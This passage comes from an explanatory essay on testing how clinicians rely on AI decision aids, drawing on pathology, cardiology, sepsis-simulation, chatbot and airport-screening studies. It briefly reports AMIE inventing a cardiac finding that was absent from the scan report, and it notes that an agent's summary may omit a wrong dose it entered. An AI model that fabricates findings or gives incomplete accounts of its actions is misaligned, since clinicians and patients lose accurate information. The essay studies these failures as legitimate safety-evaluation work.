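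The review also cites two hospital studies in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, so the aid made no difference to patients. Under-reliance may therefore be a bigger problem at work than it appears in a test full of planted errors.

### When the errors are rare and natural

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without a working AI model, in random order and at least four weeks apart. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The prediction on screen was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with the model (2.3%), compared with about half the advice in the set that Choudhury and colleagues used. Every pathologist read every case, so the 120 readings come from only 15 cases.

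| When the prediction was wrong | Readings (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Pathologist matched it, and had been wrong without AI too | 81 |
| Pathologist matched it, but had been right without AI | 12 |
| Pathologist gave the right diagnosis | 26 |
| Pathologist gave a different wrong diagnosis | 1 |

When the model was wrong, the pathologists ended up with its answer in 77.5% of 120 readings. This figure overstates over-reliance, because in most of those readings they had also got the case wrong on their own. Guo and colleagues count only the other 12 as harm from the AI, which is 0.2% of all readings. As in the study of tumour-cell estimates, dividing by all readings makes the harm look too rare. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right (12 + 26 + 1), so the pathologists changed at least 31% of their right answers to the model's wrong one.

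In about 350 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong although the model's prediction was right. That was nearly four times the number of readings in which the diagnosis matched a wrong prediction. A pathologist who accepted every prediction would have been right 97.7% of the time. A test set seeded with wrong advice gives researchers enough of it to study how people handle it, but only a natural sample shows how much each kind of mistake matters at the aid's real error rate.

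The pathologists were still reading past cases for a study rather than doing live work. Guo and colleagues had chosen the frozen sections (tissue examined during surgery) because they were hard to diagnose.

The researchers also ran the model on 1,357 consecutive patients in routine care, but they did not measure how pathologists used its predictions in that part. The results still show that an aid's errors can change between stored cases and new patients. One task was to predict from the lung tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The chance that the model would score a random patient with spread above a random patient without it fell from 97.5% on the hospital's older cases to 84.9% on the new ones. The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A designer who based a reliance test on the older cases would have included too few of these false alarms.

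### Errors that nobody reported

Natural errors are harder to count when the advice is a long document. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients, most of whom had a suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. AMIE supplied a full written assessment and answered questions in a chat. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had AI help found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it.

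In seven of the 107 cases (6.5%), the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In one case AMIE described abnormal muscle ridges in the heart that the scan report didn't mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations.

The data can't support that conclusion, because only the cardiologists who used AMIE counted its hallucinations. If one of them believed an invented finding, it would be missing from both the total and the number caught. Researchers would see seven reports whether the cardiologists caught all seven hallucinations or seven of 14. To calculate a detection rate, someone else has to compare every AMIE assessment with the patient's record, without seeing the cardiologist's judgment of the assessment.

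The lower error rate is better evidence because it comes from the specialists. It suggests that AMIE did more good than harm overall, though some of the remaining errors may be hallucinations that a cardiologist accepted. O'Sullivan and colleagues didn't use AMIE in live care because they don't consider language models ready for it. As a result, the cardiologists couldn't catch false claims by questioning or examining the patients, as they might at work.

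### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Researchers can add some of the missing realism without risk to patients. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Doctors had to gather information for themselves, as they did in the spoken consultations that tested the diagnostic copilot.

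Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and could change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The recommendation was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient with leaky heart valves whose pressure was already high. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the team piloted the cases on other intensive care doctors.

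Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with about 1 for the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study. The physicians' c of 0.2 indicates a slight lean towards rejecting recommendations. But the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are.

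The paper's abstract gives 92% instead of 83% because the higher figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help is a real safeguard that written cases usually leave out. But physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some would have asked anyway. The abstract also compares the 92% with the 29% for safe advice, although the 29% doesn't include requests for help.

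The room let the researchers study pressure from a colleague. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had stopped an unsafe recommendation gave in and accepted it. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen. Real nurses also don't follow a script, and they may know the patient better than the doctor does.

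Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look at its explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more often. They may have remembered what they had read on the chart and monitor, or the dose may have looked wrong at a glance. If it did look wrong at a glance, we can learn little from the result about subtle errors such as the double dose of enoxaparin.

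The simulation also lacked some of the difficulties of intensive care. Physicians had no other patients competing for their attention and no time pressure, and they made one decision per patient instead of adjusting treatment as the patient responded. They had also heard that the AI was still untested on live patients, which may have made them more careful than they would be with an approved product.

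### What reliance scores leave out

Making a study's setting more realistic doesn't help if researchers measure the wrong thing. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of clinical AI depend too heavily on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They object, among other things, that an accept-or-reject score can't show when clinicians follow only part of the advice, as physicians did with the sepsis recommendations.

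Another objection is that the AI often has a different role in the test than at work. In a typical experiment, the clinician reads the advice just before deciding. In a hospital, the same advice might appear after she has entered the order, too late to be useful, or as an alert that interrupts her while she is with someone else.

Another objection is that the AI's task is only part of the clinician's job. Suppose an aid wrongly suggests pneumonia, and the doctor orders a scan that reveals a clot in the lung. A diagnosis test would record that the aid misled her, even though the patient got the right treatment. Finally, an aid may be useful in ways unrelated to its advice. For instance, clinicians may use its explanations to talk to patients or justify a decision to colleagues.

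Designers can address much of the problem of partial reliance, and some of the problem of narrow tasks, by letting clinicians write a full treatment plan, including tests and follow-up. The plan should also record harm, since a wrong suggestion can lead to a needless biopsy. Unexpected uses are a reason to study benefits more broadly, but safety tests remain just as necessary, because an aid that helps doctors talk to patients can still lead those doctors to prescribe overdoses.

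The mismatch in roles is the most serious objection, because no scoring method can fix it. Sivaraman and colleagues say researchers shouldn't expect results for an AI in one role to hold for an AI in another. They want researchers to keep using reliance measures, but in a more realistic workflow.

Controlled tests are useful because researchers can't easily tell from hospital records what caused a mistake. The same patients are often hard for both the aid and the clinician, so wrong advice and wrong decisions would tend to occur together even if every clinician ignored the aid.

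In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues asked 34 medical students to diagnose nine patients with chest X-rays. Each student saw three patients with correct AI findings, three with incorrect findings and three with none. Their diagnoses were right 81% of the time with correct findings, 49% with incorrect ones and 60% without any. The researchers randomly assigned which patients came with which type of advice, so differences in how hard the patients were to diagnose are unlikely to explain the gap.

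Lyell and colleagues add that testing automation bias in live care may be neither feasible nor ethical, because researchers would have to expose patients to wrong advice. They also accept that a simulation can show that advice changes a decision or a planned treatment, but not that patients do better or worse as a result. A hospital needs a controlled test to find out whether wrong advice misleads its staff, and data from practice to find out how often that happens and how much harm it does.

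### Chatbots and agents

Because a chatbot's reply depends on the question, a designer can't be sure that every participant will come across the same error.

Even a clinician who is shown the error may not read it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. When the clinicians could use the models freely, they mostly asked simple questions to look things up, scanned the reply for one detail that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist and had the clinicians send it a formal clinical note.

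If a wrong dose appears in the fourth paragraph of the AI's answer and the clinician stops reading at the second, she has neither accepted nor rejected it. Researchers should therefore score what she finally prescribes and check the transcript for whether the error appeared at all. Screen recordings or eye tracking could show whether she read the error.

Researchers can plant a flaw during the conversation instead of scripting the reply. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a testbed for this. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. When they sent a message, a hidden observer could add instructions before it reached the model, for example to make the reply worse or to correct an earlier flaw. Participants then accepted or rejected the reply and rated it, producing 144 recorded steps.

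The software kept two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimated how trustworthy the system was, using the observer's notes on each planted flaw or correction. The other estimated the participant's trust, mainly from whether she accepted the replies. When the scores differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software displayed a warning and could prompt the observer to step in.

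In one legal session, the observer planted a flaw that cut the system's score from 0.73 to 0.49. The participant's score stayed at 0.88 at first, then fell to 0.65 one step later, after she had seen and rated the reply. But across all sessions, the observer made the chatbot worse 25 times, and the participant's score did not change after 16 of those changes.

People may have missed fewer than 16 of the 25 flaws, since some participants may have noticed a flaw but accepted the reply because the rest of it was useful. The observer also decided how serious each flaw was, and the paper describes no pilot showing that a careful person could have found it. On the other hand, participants could see the system's score on their screen, so a sudden drop may have alerted some of them to a flaw they would otherwise have missed.

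The scores can also mislead. The system's score started every session at 0.925, which was its underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.66. The software therefore classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had read any replies. Ding and colleagues report this as a fault in their design and present the study as a trial of the software rather than as evidence about users.

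They also describe a conflict that any such testbed will face. To be sure that a planted flaw is the only thing wrong with a reply, researchers have to choose tasks that the chatbot otherwise does well. But people show how well they can judge a chatbot mainly on tasks where the quality of its replies varies naturally.

A practical compromise is to keep the flaw the same and let the chatbot's wording vary. For example, the designer might have the chatbot ignore the kidney result whenever a participant asks about enoxaparin. After the session, a reviewer who doesn't know what the participant prescribed checks whether the flaw appeared in the reply, whether the chatbot later corrected it, and whether it made any other mistakes. The main comparison should still include everyone who was assigned a flawed chatbot, even those who never saw the flaw, because people who ask more questions may differ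 from those who ask fewer.

With an agent, the error may be in an action instead of a sentence. If an agent drafts orders for a ward, researchers can run it on a copy of the record system, have it put the wrong dose in one of 15 orders, and see whether the clinician changes that order before she approves the batch. They should save the state of the system before and after approval, since the agent's summary may omit the dose.

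### Planting test items in live work

Airports have long planted test items in real work. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image.

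In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests an officer needs to take before her score is reliable. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than chance. It took about 100 tests per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, provided that officers missed more than a tenth of the fakes.

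A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, predicts the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability]

| Planted items per person | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 171 | 0.80 |
| 386 | 0.90 |

Buser and colleagues cite advice that scores with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The 24-case plan may fall far short of this, because each clinician meets only six errors. If clinicians resemble the baggage screeners in the first row, almost all the variation in their individual scores would be due to luck. A hospital could use the plan to assess a group, but not to decide which clinicians may use the aid.

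The airport scores also predicted how well officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Reliance studies rarely compare scores on artificial items with performance on real ones.

The method has practical problems even at airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked physically wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of bags. Officers may therefore learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for threats. They have a strong incentive to do well, because at many airports those who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

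In medicine, the main problem is ethical. A projected gun isn't really in the bag, so no one is endangered when an officer misses it, but a real patient may receive a planted double dose if a clinician accepts it. Software could block the order at the last moment, but a hospital shouldn't let a patient's safety depend on that block working every time.

A safer method is to add fictitious patients to the queue. Some screening systems for checked luggage similarly show a complete stored image of a bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a real bag. This lets staff remove unrealistic images beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. A hospital would likewise need to include some fictitious patients for whom the AI's advice is correct.

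Fictitious patients suit work done remotely, such as reading X-rays or reviewing medicines, but not work that requires a bedside examination. The software must keep these patients out of pharmacy orders, bills and research records, and tell the clinician afterwards which patient was invented. Staff should know that the testing programme exists and who will see their scores. The hospital also has to limit how much time the tests take from real patients.

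Collecting enough data can be slow. If a pharmacist reviews 50 recommendations a day and 2% of them are planted errors, she would need 100 working days to see 100 planted errors. Each planted error also makes the aid look slightly worse than it is, which could lead her to reject more good advice.

### Checks before approving a system

Before a hospital approves an AI aid based on a test result, it should compare the test with the work the test is meant to represent. Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down what would delay approval.

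| Check | Reason to delay approval |
|---|---|
| Run the exact version on several hundred consecutive patients without showing staff its advice | Frequent or dangerous errors appear that the test didn't include |
| Compare the test with the planned use: who sees the advice, when, and what they can do with it | The aid will have a different role, or less experienced staff will use it |
| Repeat some cases with full-length records, interruptions and access to colleagues | Staff catch clearly fewer subtle errors, or reject much more good advice |
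| Recalculate the expected harm using the aid's real error rate and the worst plausible catch rate | The aid no longer does more good than harm |
| Start on one ward, with independent reviewers checking a random sample of accepted and rejected advice | Reviewers find more harmful decisions than the hospital agreed to tolerate |

When the hospital calculates harm, it should use the low end of the margin of error instead of the average. If staff caught 60% of subtle errors, give or take 12 percentage points, it should ask whether the aid would still be safe if they caught 48%.

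The last check has to cover enough decisions to find rare harm. If reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean reviews, that limit is 1%, which would mean ten harmful decisions a week on wards where clinicians accept 1,000 recommendations a week. To bring the limit down to one a week, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 accepted recommendations and find nothing harmful.

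An update to the model can make earlier test results invalid. The hospital should rerun the aid on a fresh sample of patients after each update, and repeat the test with staff if the aid's errors have changed.
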